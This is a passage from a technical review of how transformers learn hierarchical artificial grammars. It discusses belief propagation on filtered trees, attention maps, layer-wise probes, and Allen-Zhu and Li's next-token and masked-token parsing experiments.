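A learner can also use correlations to find the hidden symbols. Pairs of leaves that descend from the same symbol all have the same correlation with the missing leaf, so the learner can group them and treat the group as one symbol. It can then repeat this one level up. Counting whole strings would take far more data, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length.

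Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on datasets of increasing size. The test loss fell in steps, roughly at the predicted sizes. Transformers that received only the last few leaves stopped improving at the step for that many leaves. They also trained models on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, one character at a time. For these models, the dataset size at which the loss levelled off grew with context length at the rate predicted from the measured correlations.

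The theory only partly explains the order of learning in the filtered-tree experiment. Its thresholds are numbers of training sequences, but Garnier-Brun and colleagues followed a single model through repeated passes over a fixed set. Weak correlations presumably also take more training steps to learn, but Cagnetta and Wyart have not proved that gradient descent behaves as their argument requires. The correlations in the filtered-tree data don't fall in clear steps with distance, because the pairs have uneven probabilities. Garnier-Brun and colleagues claim only that their result is consistent with the theory.

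*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) extends the theory and predicts that convolutional networks, which use the same weights at every position, improve faster than transformers because they have access to stronger correlations.

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, measured training time directly and found that the order depends on the grammar. Their strings have four leaves, the model predicts the last one, and every training step uses new strings. In what they call a dense grammar, where each symbol spreads its probability over many pairs, the models learned to use the sibling after a number of steps proportional to the vocabulary size $V$, and the first pair only after a number proportional to $V^3$. With 48 symbols, the pause between the two stages spanned about three orders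 of magnitude of training time.

In a sparse grammar, where each symbol uses only a handful of pairs, the pause disappeared. The models learned to use the sibling and the first pair together, after a number of steps roughly proportional to $\sqrt{V}$. Relative to the sibling, the first pair carried more information than in the dense grammar. Transformers trained on trees therefore do not always learn level by level. The filtered-tree grammar has only four symbols, too few to call it dense or sparse by a rule about how training time grows with the vocabulary.

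A related order of learning appears in natural text. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made artificial copies of Wikipedia articles that keep only interactions up to a chosen order, which is the number of words that take part in an interaction. They trained a four-layer masked-token model on the original articles and tested it on the copies. Its loss on copies with only low-order interactions stopped improving after about 60 passes through the data, while its loss on copies with higher-order ones continued to fall. Words in a higher-order interaction need not be far apart, so this result is a parallel to learning a tree from the bottom up rather than an instance of it.

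The levels that a model learns last may also depend more on the particular training set. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) used similar trees to train diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in small steps. They trained the same transformer on two separate datasets and compared the results with belief propagation at each level of filtering. The two models' outputs first converged, then began to diverge while their predictions were still getting closer to the exact ones. This happened when the models started to learn the finer features that the filtered versions of belief propagation leave out. The result fits the signal-to-noise account, in which a finite dataset gives only a noisy estimate of the weakest correlations.

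### Attention maps at each level of filtering

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained five masked-token models, one for each level of filtering from $k = 4$ to $k = 0$, and averaged each model's four attention matrices over 10,000 sequences.

With $k = 4$, the maps are nearly uniform. The leaves here influence each other only through the root, so treating some of them as a group would not improve the model's predictions. The uniform maps may also mean that training barely changed these layers. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found nearly uniform attention in a next-token model at the start of training. Garnier-Brun and colleagues describe most of the attention layers in the $k = 4$ case as effectively unused.

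With $k = 3$, where only siblings have strong correlations, attention concentrates on the nearest neighbours. As $k$ decreases further, the maps show larger blocks, up to about $2^{4-k}$ leaves across. For $k = 1$ and $k = 0$, the blocks are also small in the early layers and larger in the later ones. These two sets of maps look much alike, as expected, since the root has two children in both cases and the trees differ only in the probabilities of that first step.

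The order of the blocks resembles the upward pass of belief propagation, which combines pairs of leaves first, then pairs of pairs. The maps show no separate downward pass, and a four-layer transformer would have no layers left for one after the upward pass. Garnier-Brun and colleagues propose a way for a transformer to do both passes at once.

The comparison between the five models is the best evidence in the maps. All five have the same architecture and position vectors, and differ only in the correlations in their training data. The blocks change with the filter, so the position vectors alone do not produce them. The blocks also don't seem to be a simple copy of the correlations between pairs of leaves, since those correlations do not fall in steps as the distance grows.

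### What the blocks leave open

Every tree in this experiment has the same shape, so a model can use the same attention weights for every string, as a factored layer does. The implementation Garnier-Brun and colleagues propose does this, with attention weights that depend only on position.

In the small grammar, a model could give the first pair the same attention weights whether it is AA or AB. The difference between 0.69 and 0.86 would then come entirely from the values that attention carries and from the feed-forward networks. The maps show that the model has learned which positions belong together, but they can't show that it has worked out the ancestors in any particular string.

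Averaging over strings may also hide weights that vary with the symbols. If a head gives two leaves weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in half of the strings, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other half, each leaf's average weight is 0.5. A uniform block in the averaged map could therefore come from a head that always weights the leaves in the block equally, or from one that weights different leaves more heavily in different strings.

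Replacing each attention matrix with its average over many inputs and measuring the predictions again could distinguish between these possibilities. If the predictions stayed close to the exact probabilities, attention based on position alone would be enough to produce them. If they became worse, the model must have been using differences in attention between strings, which averaging removes. Garnier-Brun and colleagues did not run this test.

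The arrangement of one level per layer also partly reflects the design. The researchers gave the transformer four layers to match the tree's four rounds and make the result easier to interpret. Models with fewer layers, when trained to name the root, could still reach the best possible accuracy. A three-layer model needed about as much data as a four-layer one, and only the one-layer model needed much more. A transformer can therefore fit more than one level of the tree into a layer, at least for this task.

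Even giving a model as many layers as the tree has rounds doesn't guarantee that each layer will match one level of the tree. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer next-token model on trees with five rounds, and fitted its hidden states with a linear combination of all the symbols in the tree. The first two layers matched the lowest two levels of ancestors as expected, but the third already contained part of the information about an ancestor expected only in the fourth.

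The models trained to name the root had less readable maps despite their perfect accuracy. Garnier-Brun and colleagues explain that these models use the final hidden states of all 16 positions to name the root, so no single position has to gather all the evidence. When a model predicts a masked leaf, it uses only the hidden state at that leaf, and attention has to bring everything relevant there. The readability of an attention map therefore depends partly on which hidden states the model uses for its answer, and a map without clear blocks is weak evidence that a model has failed to learn the tree.

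## Masked-token training on filtered trees: what probes find at each layer

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of their four-layer masked-token model to test whether it had computed each string's ancestors.

### One probe for each layer and level

They fitted one probe for each pair of layer and ancestor level, with the model's weights frozen. Each probe takes the hidden state at a single position, passes it through 64 hidden units and predicts one of the four symbols. They trained the probes on $2^{14}$ (16,384) sequences with known ancestors, one sixteenth of the number used to train the model.

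The parents of the leaves, at level 3, became readable first. Each further layer made a higher ancestor readable, up to the root. This order matches the order of the blocks in the attention maps and of the upward pass in belief propagation. The researchers plot the accuracies without listing them, so the finding is about the order rather than particular values.

### The reach of attention

Before the first layer, the state at a position contains only its own leaf and its position. Attention has to bring in everything else, which limits what any probe can achieve. If a state depends only on a set $S$ of leaves, no probe can name an ancestor $z$ with an accuracy higher than

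$$\sum_{x_S} \max_a P(z = a,\, x_S)$$

The sum runs over all arrangements $x_S$ of those leaves, and the best possible probe predicts the most likely ancestor for each arrangement.

The four-leaf grammar used earlier to illustrate belief propagation is small enough to compute these limits by hand. In that grammar, A produces AA or BB with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and B produces AB or BA with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. For a probe on the last position, the limits are:

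| Leaves that reach the last position | Parent | Root |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 50% |
| The fourth | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| The third and fourth | 100% | 75% |
| All four | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand pair determines its parent $v$. The root and $v$ are both A with probability 0.45 and both B with probability 0.30, so guessing that the root is the same as $v$ is right 75% of the time.

A probe could thus predict the root far more often than chance from a state that contains no information about the first two leaves. Above-chance accuracy for a high ancestor therefore does not show that the model has combined the whole tree. To show that, the probe would have to exceed the highest accuracy possible from the next smaller block alone, which is 75% here. Belief propagation can compute the corresponding limits for 16-leaf trees if every leaf outside the block is masked.

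The attention maps suggest how the reach grows in the trained model. If the first layer connects siblings, each state then reflects two leaves. If the second layer connects neighbouring pairs, it draws on states that already reflect two leaves each, so the result reflects four. Two more layers bring the number to eight and then 16, and only then can a single state determine the root. (Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so these limits are not perfectly sharp.)

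A position's state can determine an ancestor only if attention reaches the relevant leaves, but that isn't sufficient. In the first layer, the value from each position is the sum of a symbol part and a position part. If a position gives equal weight to all 16 leaves, the symbol parts add up to a count of each symbol, with no record of where each one was. The resulting state depends on every leaf but generally doesn't determine the ancestors.

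### Checks on the probes

A probe with 64 hidden units can do some of the work of combining symbols into their parent. Suppose a state contained a leaf and its sibling, but the model had not computed their parent. Four symbols form 16 ordered pairs, and the leaf may be on the left or the right, which makes 32 cases. The probe could use one hidden unit to recognize each case and then output the parent.

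A linear probe generally could not do this. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that in similar trees, the two children together determine their parent, but the parent is not the sum of a function of one child and a function of the other.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues deal with the problem by comparing layers. The probes for a given ancestor level have the same design and training sequences at every layer, so a rise in accuracy has to come from a change in the hidden states. The probe alone therefore can't explain the rise, but two explanations remain. The model may have computed the ancestor, or attention may only have brought the necessary leaves into one state, where the probe could combine them.

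The second explanation is plausible for the parents, which a probe can look up in a single step, but much less so for the root. To get from 16 separate leaves to the root, a probe would have to learn to do 15 lookups in four nested rounds from 16,384 examples. The model has probably done most of the combining at the higher levels.

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* uses a test that could distinguish the two explanations without a probe. The test changes either a hidden symbol in the data or only the pair it produces, and measures whether the transformer's representation changes. In the small grammar, replacing AA with BB in the right-hand pair changes both leaves but not their parent. The hidden state at the first position should therefore stay the same if that position receives only the parent, and change if it receives the two leaves.

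In one of two further checks, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained the probes only on the first and last positions and tested them on all 16. Accuracy fell somewhat, but higher ancestors still became readable in later layers. The researchers attribute the drop to the probes being unable to fully separate symbol information from position information at positions they were not trained on.

These two positions make the test demanding. Below the root, every node on the path to the first leaf is a left child, and every node on the path to the last leaf is a right child. A probe that needs to know which of two symbols is the left one could therefore learn this from any level of the path. The second leaf is a right child whose parent is a left child, so a rule based on the wrong level would fail there. Much of the result survived, which suggests that the model stores ancestors in a fairly similar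 form at different positions.

The other check used the models trained on filtered trees. The researchers probed the final layer of each model on strings from full trees, where the leaves do determine every ancestor. The probes recovered ancestors accurately only up to the level where the filter had begun. With $k = 3$, they were accurate only for the parents of the leaves, and with $k = 2$, only for the parents and grandparents. A level-2 ancestor has four leaves below it, which is also the size of the largest blocks in the attention maps for $k = 2$.

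This is the most convincing check because the models differ only in their training data, while the test strings and architecture stay the same. The limit may not be absolute, because blocks in a filtered tree still share a root. Information from outside a block can therefore help a model predict masked tokens inside it, and if the model collects that information, a probe could use it to guess higher ancestors better than chance.

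### An untrained network and an intervention

Garnier-Brun and colleagues do not report probe scores for an untrained network. Probes might recover some of the ancestors even from a network with random weights, because it also mixes information between positions.

Cagnetta and Acevedo explain how a linear probe can succeed on an untrained layer of their next-token model. There are only 32 possible strings up to and including the first position, and only 256 up to and including the second, while each hidden state has 768 numbers. A randomly initialized layer can therefore give every possible string its own direction, which lets the probe read any property of the string, including the parent.

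The same argument applies less directly to the filtered-tree model, where every position can receive information from all 16 leaves and there are 4.3 billion possible strings. But two leaves have only 16 possible arrangements, and each state has 128 numbers. An untrained network might do reasonably well on parents and badly on the root, but we can't know how much of each score came from training without measuring it.

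The filtered models only partly substitute for an untrained network. They show that whether the probe can read high ancestors depends on how the model was trained, not just on the architecture and the probe. But training on heavily filtered trees concentrates attention on near neighbours and may remove information about distant leaves that an untrained network would have kept.

Correlations within the tree can also raise probe scores. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's model, linear probes recovered 11–23% of a parent's variance wherever the hidden state encoded its children, even when the state had no separate code for the parent. Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore reversed the regression and predicted the hidden state from all the tree's symbols at once. A symbol then counts only if it explains something about the state that no other single symbol does.

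A linear probe can read an ancestor accurately even when that ancestor makes up only a small part of what the state contains. In the model's third layer, a probe could read one ancestor of eight leaves almost perfectly, although the ancestor's code accounted for at most about 10% of the state's variance.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also report no intervention on the hidden states, so their results do not show whether the model's predictions depend on the ancestors that the probes found. This dependence is most doubtful for the root. Belief propagation predicts the fourth leaf of the small tree from the third leaf and $u$, the parent of the first two, by summing over the possible values of the root. A model could make the same prediction without determining the root's value. If a probe can read the root after the last layer, the state must contain information about most of the string, but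 the model may not use the root itself in its predictions.

The lower ancestors have a clearer purpose, because predictions at other positions depend on them. If the fourth leaf is masked, attention has to bring information about $u$ from the first two positions. One could erase $u$ from the states at those two positions and measure the prediction again. When the third leaf is A, the probability that the fourth is also A should be 0.69 if $u$ is A and 0.86 if $u$ is B before the erasure. If the model relies on the erased information, both predictions should move towards 0.74, the value for a model that ignores the first pair.

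Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, intervened in this way on language models navigating artificial trees. They used linear probes to find the directions in the hidden states that encode a node's depth and the distance between two nodes. Removing these directions worsened performance on the task. The result does not carry over directly to the filtered-tree work, because depth and distance describe a tree's shape, while the filtered-tree probes test for its symbols.

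Reusing the trained model gives weaker evidence. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained models on masked leaves, then trained them further to predict the root, either with the original weights frozen or with all weights free to change. The earlier training made the root easier to learn. The models had therefore stored information useful for finding the root, but this does not show that they used the root to predict leaves.

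### Belief propagation in one upward pass

The upward and downward passes of belief propagation would take about $2\ell$ layers for a tree with $\ell$ rounds of branching if each step used one layer. Garnier-Brun and colleagues worked out by hand how a transformer could do the whole computation in $\ell$ layers.

In their design, each position stores four things:

- $q$ numbers for the upward message from the leaf's current ancestor, which at the start is the leaf itself
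- $q$ numbers for the upward message from that ancestor's sibling, called the complementary ancestor
- $q^2$ numbers for a table that makes the downward pass unnecessary
- $\ell$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, for the right and left turns on the path from the root to the leaf

The total is $q^2 + 2q + \ell$. With four symbols and four rounds, this is 28, well below the 128 numbers in the trained model's hidden states.

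Attention uses only the turns. In the first layer, the score between two positions is highest if their paths agree on every turn except the last, which is true only of siblings. In the second layer, it is highest if the paths first differ at the second-to-last turn, whatever the last turn is. This selects the other pair in the same block of four. In a 16-leaf tree, the third layer selects four leaves, and the fourth selects the eight leaves in the other half of the string.

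A large constant $\beta$ multiplies the scores, so the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the selected leaves. In the small tree, the fourth position has a first-layer score of $2\beta$ with the third, 0 with itself and with the first, and $-2\beta$ with the second. With $\beta = 5$, the third position already receives more than 99.9% of the weight.

The values then carry the upward messages from the selected block. All leaves in the block have the same current ancestor and hold the same message for it, so averaging over them returns that message. The feed-forward network uses the table $M$ to combine it with the position's own message, which gives the message for the next ancestor up.

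The combination requires products of two numbers, which a feed-forward network can't compute directly. It can approximate them by using the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\right]$$

and replacing each square with a series of straight segments. The number of hidden units grows in proportion to $q^3$, or only $q^2$ for grammars in which no two symbols share a pair. The trained models had 2,048 hidden units in each feed-forward network.

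The downward pass normally has to wait until the upward pass reaches the root, because the evidence from above affects how likely each value of the parent is. The $q^2$ table avoids the wait by covering every possible value in advance. Let $R(a, x)$ be the weight for symbol $x$ at the leaf if its highest ancestor so far is $a$. When the next layer supplies the message $\bar m$ from the complementary ancestor, the table becomes

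$$R_{\text{new}}(a, x) \propto \sum_{b,c} M_{abc}\, R(b, x)\, \bar m(c)$$

for an ancestor $b$ that is a left child, with the order of $b$ and $c$ reversed for a right child. After the last layer, a sum over the possible roots, weighted by their probabilities, gives the prediction.

The earlier example, with AA in the first pair, A as the third leaf and the fourth leaf masked, requires only two updates. After the first layer, the third leaf gives $R(A, A) = 0.9$ and $R(B, B) = 0.6$, and the other two entries are zero. In the second layer, the message from the first pair fixes $u$ as A. The root can then be A with $v$ also A, which gives $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for an A at the masked leaf, or B with $v$ also B, which gives $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ for a B. The two root values are equally likely, so the probability of A is $0.81/(0.81 + 0.36) \approx 0.69$. Belief propagation with a separate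 downward pass gave the same answer.

With $2\ell$ layers, the $q^2$ table could shrink to $q$ numbers. The design therefore uses fewer layers but needs wider hidden states. For trees filtered at level $k$, it needs only $\ell - k$ layers, and the last layer combines all $2^k$ messages at the root.

### An existence proof and the trained network

The design proves that a transformer of this size can implement belief propagation, with one layer for each level of the tree. Training may not produce the weights used in the design, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues say the design is not an exact explanation of the trained network.

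The trained network differs from the basic design in at least one detail. In the design, each layer overwrites the message for the previous ancestor, so a leaf's parent should no longer be fully readable at the end. But in the model trained with $k = 2$, probes on the final layer could still recover the parents as well as the grandparents. The researchers note that the design could keep this information if each position stored another $q(\ell - 1)$ numbers, or 12 in this case. Because an existence proof is easy to amend in this way, a partial match is only modest evidence that the trained network implements the design.

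Different procedures can give the same output. In the small grammar, A produces pairs with an even number of Bs and B produces pairs with an odd number, so the root is A whenever the string has an even number of Bs. A single layer with uniform attention could count the Bs, and its feed-forward network could turn the count into the root. This model would predict every root correctly without computing either of the two level-1 ancestors.

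Probes could detect such a shortcut, because the root would be readable from the first layer on, while the parent of a given pair often would not be. The order found in the trained model is evidence against this kind of shortcut. But many procedures that combine ever larger blocks would produce the same order, including ones that use different messages or handle two levels in one layer.

The design also doesn't fit the three-layer models that learned to name the root about as well as four-layer ones. In three layers it would get only as far as the two ancestors at level 1, and the final readout generally can't supply the missing step. The readout is linear, so it adds a contribution $f(u)$ from the left half of the string to a contribution $g(v)$ from the right half. In the small grammar, the sum would have to be positive for AA and BB and negative for AB and BA, but

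$$[f(A) + g(A)] + [f(B) + g(B)] = [f(A) + g(B)] + [f(B) + g(A)]$$

and the two sides cannot have opposite signs. Most grammars with four symbols present a similar obstacle. A successful three-layer model must therefore resolve more than one level within some layer, or find the root in another way.

A four-layer model could do the same, since its training doesn't force it to spread the computation evenly across its layers. But predicting a masked leaf from a single hidden state may leave it less freedom, and the probe results suggest that the four-layer masked-token model learned to process roughly one level per layer.

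## Next-token models trained on artificial grammars

All the filtered trees had the same shape, so a transformer could find siblings by position alone. Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars remove this shortcut because a hidden symbol can produce either two or three others. A position that ends a constituent in one string may therefore fall mid-constituent in another. Allen-Zhu and Li also train their main models to predict the next token instead of masked tokens.

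### Grammars with local ambiguity

The main grammars have seven levels, from the root at level 0 to the leaves at level 6. In the hardest one, each level below the root has only three possible symbols, and each hidden symbol below the root has three or four equally likely rules. Half the strings have between 191 and 302 leaves, and the longest possible string has 729.

With so few symbols, the same leaves often fit several constituents. The lowest rules of the hardest grammar include these five:

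$$7 \to 2\,2\,1 \qquad 8 \to 1\,2 \qquad 8 \to 3\,3\,1 \qquad 9 \to 3\,3 \qquad 9 \to 1\,1$$

Suppose that a constituent begins at the first symbol of 3 3 1 1 2 2. These leaves may come from two 9s and an unfinished 7, divided as 3 3 | 1 1 | 2 2. They may also come from two 8s and an unfinished 7, divided as 3 3 1 | 1 2 | 2. If the next leaf is 1, the first division is right, and if it is 2, the second is. The same ambiguity occurs higher in the tree. The symbol 11 can produce 9 7 or 9 7 7, so a 9 followed by a 7 may or may not be a complete 11.

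The whole string nearly always has only one tree, but finding it generally takes an algorithm that keeps track of the alternatives. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted such grammars because easier ones would reveal little. For example, a GPT with only 135,000 parameters learned a grammar taken from parsed English sentences, and about 95% of the strings it generated were grammatical.

For the hard grammars, the first model used the design of the smaller GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads and 86 million parameters. It trained for 100,000 steps on about 4.9 billion symbols, always from new strings, so memorization could not help. The second was a GPT with relative attention, whose scores use the distance between two positions instead of their places in the input. The third, DeBERTa, has the same size and also uses relative attention, but it trains by masked-token prediction. Each model had a single training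 run, so differences of a fraction of a percentage point mean little.

### Reading ancestors from all positions

At the first leaf of a constituent, a next-token model's hidden state usually can't determine the ancestor. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore let their probe use the hidden states $h_k$ at every position $k$ to predict the ancestor of leaf $i$:

$$G_i = \sum_{r=1}^{16} \sum_k w^{(r)}_{ik}\, f_r(h_k)$$

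Each $f_r$ is a linear function that scores every hidden symbol. The weights $w^{(r)}_{ik}$ come from a softmax over trained position vectors. They resemble attention weights, but they are the same for every string, so the probe is linear in the hidden states. The probe can add up evidence from many positions, but it can't locate the constituents of a particular string and then read the states there.

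The probes gave these accuracies, in percent, on the final layer of models trained on the hardest grammar:

| Model | Level 5 (parents) | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT with relative attention | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained GPT | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

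The untrained network does surprisingly well at both ends of the table. Near the leaves, a few neighbouring symbols greatly narrow down the possible parents, and near the root, position helps to predict the symbol. The root can produce 20 21, 20 19 21, 21 19 19 or 20 20. Three of these four begin with 20, so a probe that always answered 20 near the start of a string would be right 75% of the time.

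The 85.9% for GPT at level 1 is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. The trained network made about 55% fewer errors than the untrained one at level 1 and about 90% fewer at level 3. With relative attention, the reduction at level 1 was 79%.

Allen-Zhu and Li also probed each of the 12 layers and found that ancestors closer to the root became readable only in deeper layers. Their probe received every position at every layer, so attention gathering more leaves into a single state can't explain this pattern. It could have explained some of the similar pattern with the filtered trees, where the probe received only one state. A linear probe also can't combine children into a parent nonlinearly, so the pattern is good evidence that the layers themselves combine symbols.

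The same order appeared during training. After 2,500 steps, the ordinary GPT scored 99.5% for parents, 84.2% at level 4 and 57.2% at level 3. It scored 68.7% at level 1, almost the same as the untrained network. After 25,000 steps, the three highest levels had reached 90.6%, 76.3% and 74.4%, and all were still rising.

### Reading ancestors at the end of a constituent

A probe that combines hundreds of states can show that together they contain the tree, but not which states contain each part. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore restricted the probe to predicting each ancestor from only the state at the last leaf of that ancestor's constituent, or from that state and its two immediate neighbours.

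The natural place to look for information about a constituent is its last leaf, because a next-token model has received the whole constituent by then. The next leaf can also help, because it may show whether an ambiguous constituent has ended.

The stricter probes recovered the ancestors almost exactly for the GPT models, but did poorly for DeBERTa on ancestors near the root. A masked-token model can use leaves on both sides, so it does not need to store an ancestor at the last leaf. DeBERTa may have scored lower on this test partly because it stores ancestors elsewhere, although its scores at the two highest levels were also lower when the probe used all positions.

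The stricter test assumes that the researcher knows where constituents end. Allen-Zhu and Li checked separately whether the states also contain this information. At level 4, a probe using all positions identified ends with 98.3% accuracy for GPT and 85.6% for the untrained network. At level 1, the accuracies were 99.7% and 99.4%. These are hard to interpret because only about one leaf in a hundred ends a level-1 constituent, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be about 99% accurate.

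The probing results also held for grammars whose branches have different depths. Allen-Zhu and Li did not probe for grammars in which many strings have several possible trees, because a leaf then has no single correct ancestor to use as a label.

### Attention with the effect of distance removed

Most of the variation in the attention weights followed the distance between positions. Some heads attended mainly to nearby positions and others much further back, even in the GPT with absolute position embeddings. This makes a raw attention map hard to interpret. A constituent end tends to be close to the previous one, so a head that favours all nearby positions will also favour nearby ends.

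Allen-Zhu and Li removed the average effect of distance. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on an earlier position $j$, they computed

$$B_{ij} = A_{ij} - \bar{A}_{i-j}$$

where $\bar{A}_{i-j}$ is the head's average weight for all pairs the same distance apart. Suppose a head puts an average weight of 0.02 on the leaf seven positions back. If it puts 0.05 on that leaf in some string, $B_{ij}$ is 0.03.

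The remaining weights peaked when $j$ was the last leaf of a constituent and fell quickly one or two leaves to either side. They were higher still when both positions were constituent ends, and highest when those ends were nearest each other, counted in constituents instead of leaves. This held whether the two ends were at the same level or at different levels, and different layers handled different levels.

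The pattern was less sharp around the attending position $i$ than around the position it attended to. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to ambiguity, since it may not yet be clear at $i$ whether a constituent has ended.

Subtracting the average for each distance doesn't remove the effect of the symbols. In the hardest grammar, the symbol 3 makes up about 31% of the leaves but only about 11% of the leaves that end a constituent, if 7, 8 and 9 are equally common. A head that gave less weight to every 3 would therefore show some extra attention to constituent ends. The preference for the nearest ends would be much harder to explain this way.

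### The argument for dynamic programming

Dynamic programming solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones and combining them. A parser of this kind fills in a table $D(i, j, a)$, which is true if hidden symbol $a$ can produce leaves $i+1$ to $j$. For a rule $a \to b\,c$, it uses

$$D(k,i,b) \text{ and } D(i,j,c) \;\Rightarrow\; D(k,j,a)$$

For example, the leaves 3 3 1 1 2 2 1 divide into 3 3, 1 1 and 2 2 1, which come from the symbols 9, 9 and 7. The second 9 covers leaves 3 and 4, and the 7 covers leaves 5 to 7. Since the symbol 11 can produce 9 7, the parser can record an 11 over leaves 3 to 7.

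In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, the transformer stores the 9 near position 4 and the 7 near position 7. To combine them, position 7 has to read from position 4. The two positions are the ends of neighbouring constituents at the same level, which is one of the types of pair that receive extra attention.

Generating a string requires a second table, which records the symbols that can come next. Suppose an 11 may start after leaf 2, and leaves 3 and 4 turn out to be a 9. The rule for 11 then allows a 7 to start at leaf 5. To work this out, position 4 has to read from position 2, where the constituent before the 9 ended and where the model would have stored that an 11 was possible. The two levels can differ in this case, and the attention weights favour such pairs as well. (The two tables together are a yes-or-no counterpart of the inside-outside algorithm.)

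A transformer could order and prune these computations in exponentially many ways, so Allen-Zhu and Li do not try to identify which one it uses. They argue that every version needs the same entries from the true tree and the same kind of reading between ends, and that both are visible in the trained model.

However, these probes test only the entries that belong to the true tree. A full parser also has to store possibilities that later turn out to be wrong. After 3 3 1 1 2 2, it would hold both 9 9 and 8 8 as candidates until the next leaf arrived. A model that kept only its best guess and corrected it later would often pass the same probes once the ambiguity was resolved. Probing the model's states for both candidates before the next leaf arrives could distinguish it from a full parser.

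### Models with fixed attention

Allen-Zhu and Li used two models to test how much the attention pattern matters. In one, the attention weights are learned but depend only on the distance between symbols. The other is the variant of GPT-2 with constant, uniform weights, in which each layer's eight heads average over the previous 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 symbols. This variant learned the grammars even though its attention matrices could not depend on a string's tree.

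The model with uniform attention scored 93.5% on level-1 ancestors, the same as GPT with relative attention and well above the ordinary GPT's 85.9%. The model whose attention weights depend on distance scored 93.9%. A probe can therefore recover the tree even when the model has no learned pattern of attention between constituent ends.

This doesn't rule out dynamic programming in either model. A feed-forward network could write a large vector at positions where a constituent ends and almost nothing elsewhere, so a uniform average would mostly carry information from those positions. Several window lengths would also let the model separate nearby symbols from distant ones. For example, 31 times the average over 31 symbols minus 15 times the average over the nearest 15 gives the sum over the 16 more distant ones. The selection would then happen in the value vectors, which an attention map doesn't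 show.

Attention that depends on the symbols seems to help prediction. On the hardest grammar, the divergence from the true next-symbol probabilities was 0.00093 for the model that uses distance alone and 0.00043 for GPT with relative attention. The two models otherwise have the same design, so the comparison is fairly clean. Attention that depends on the symbols did not make the tree more readable, though.

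These models were trained separately from scratch, so they show what other networks can do without attention between ends but not whether the ordinary GPT relies on it. As with the filtered trees, replacing the ordinary GPT's attention weights with averages, here $\bar{A}_{i-j}$, would test this directly.

### What each position stores

Cagnetta and Acevedo describe what a next-token model represents at each position when the trees have a fixed shape. Their data come from the Random Hierarchy Model, which draws its rules at random once and then uses them for every string. This experiment uses 32 symbols, each of which can expand into eight equally likely pairs, and each string has 32 leaves.

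The tree limits what the model has to keep. Once it has read 31 leaves, the last one depends on them only through five symbols:

- leaf 31
- the parent of leaves 29 and 30
- the ancestor of leaves 25 to 28
- the ancestor of leaves 17 to 24
- the ancestor of leaves 1 to 16

The hidden states largely followed this scheme in the early layers. After the first layer, each even position encoded the parent of the pair it completes, and each odd position encoded its own leaf. After the second layer, position 4 encoded the ancestor of leaves 1 to 4, and position 3 now also encoded the parent of leaves 1 and 2. After the third layer, position 8 encoded the ancestor of leaves 1 to 8, and positions 5 to 7 now also encoded the ancestor of leaves 1 to 4.

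An ancestor thus appears in the state at the last leaf of its constituent, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's stricter test. It then stays in the following states as long as the next predictions depend on it. From the third layer on, the states match this scheme less closely, and some ancestors persist longer than it requires.

Cagnetta and Acevedo checked this persistence by measuring the average dot product between the hidden state at position 31 and earlier states. The ancestor of leaves 17 to 24 should be present from position 24 to position 31, and the ancestor of leaves 25 to 28 only from position 28. The similarity between states should therefore drop at two, four and eight positions back. It roughly did so in the fourth layer, and the three stored ancestors together accounted for 55–95% of the similarity.

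These results come from one grammar and one training run. They describe what the states contain but do not test whether the model's predictions depend on that content. They do make the storage part of the dynamic programming account more specific by showing which positions hold each ancestor and for how long. However, the tree is fixed, so the model never has to decide where a constituent ends.

### Masked-token models and high ancestors

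The masked-token model of Garnier-Brun and colleagues encoded ancestors up to the root, while DeBERTa had trouble with the two highest levels of Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest grammar. DeBERTa did slightly better than GPT near the leaves.

Allen-Zhu and Li expected this weakness. They argue that a model can restore a masked leaf by matching patterns in the surrounding 20 or so symbols, without parsing the whole string. When a level-1 constituent ends, the next leaf depends on what the root's rule allows next. A next-token model has to predict that leaf without seeing any later ones, while a masked-token model can usually identify the new constituent from the leaves around the gap.

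In a filtered tree with 16 leaves, the nearest 20 symbols include the whole string. Because the tree's shape was fixed, that model also didn't have to find the constituents, and it made about 1,000 passes through its training data before it reached the best accuracy. Its success on high ancestors is therefore compatible with DeBERTa's difficulty.

But string length can't be the whole explanation. On three other grammars, with three symbols per level and strings of 200 to 300 leaves, DeBERTa scored above 99% at the two highest levels. Each symbol has two rules in two of these grammars and two or three in the third, compared with three or four in the hardest grammar. In Cagnetta and Wyart's theory, each additional level divides the correlation between leaves by roughly the number of rules per symbol, so distant leaves are more useful for predicting a missing one when symbols have fewer rules.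 High ancestors may therefore have helped DeBERTa more on the easier grammars.

DeBERTa may also have needed longer training, because it predicts only about 15% of the symbols in a string, while a next-token model predicts all of them. After 37,500 of its 100,000 steps, the ordinary GPT scored 81.2% and 77.9% at the two highest levels, close to DeBERTa's final 84.0% and 77.5%. So the gap at these levels could come from slower learning rather than a limit on what masked-token training can achieve.

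### Learning to parse from local statistics

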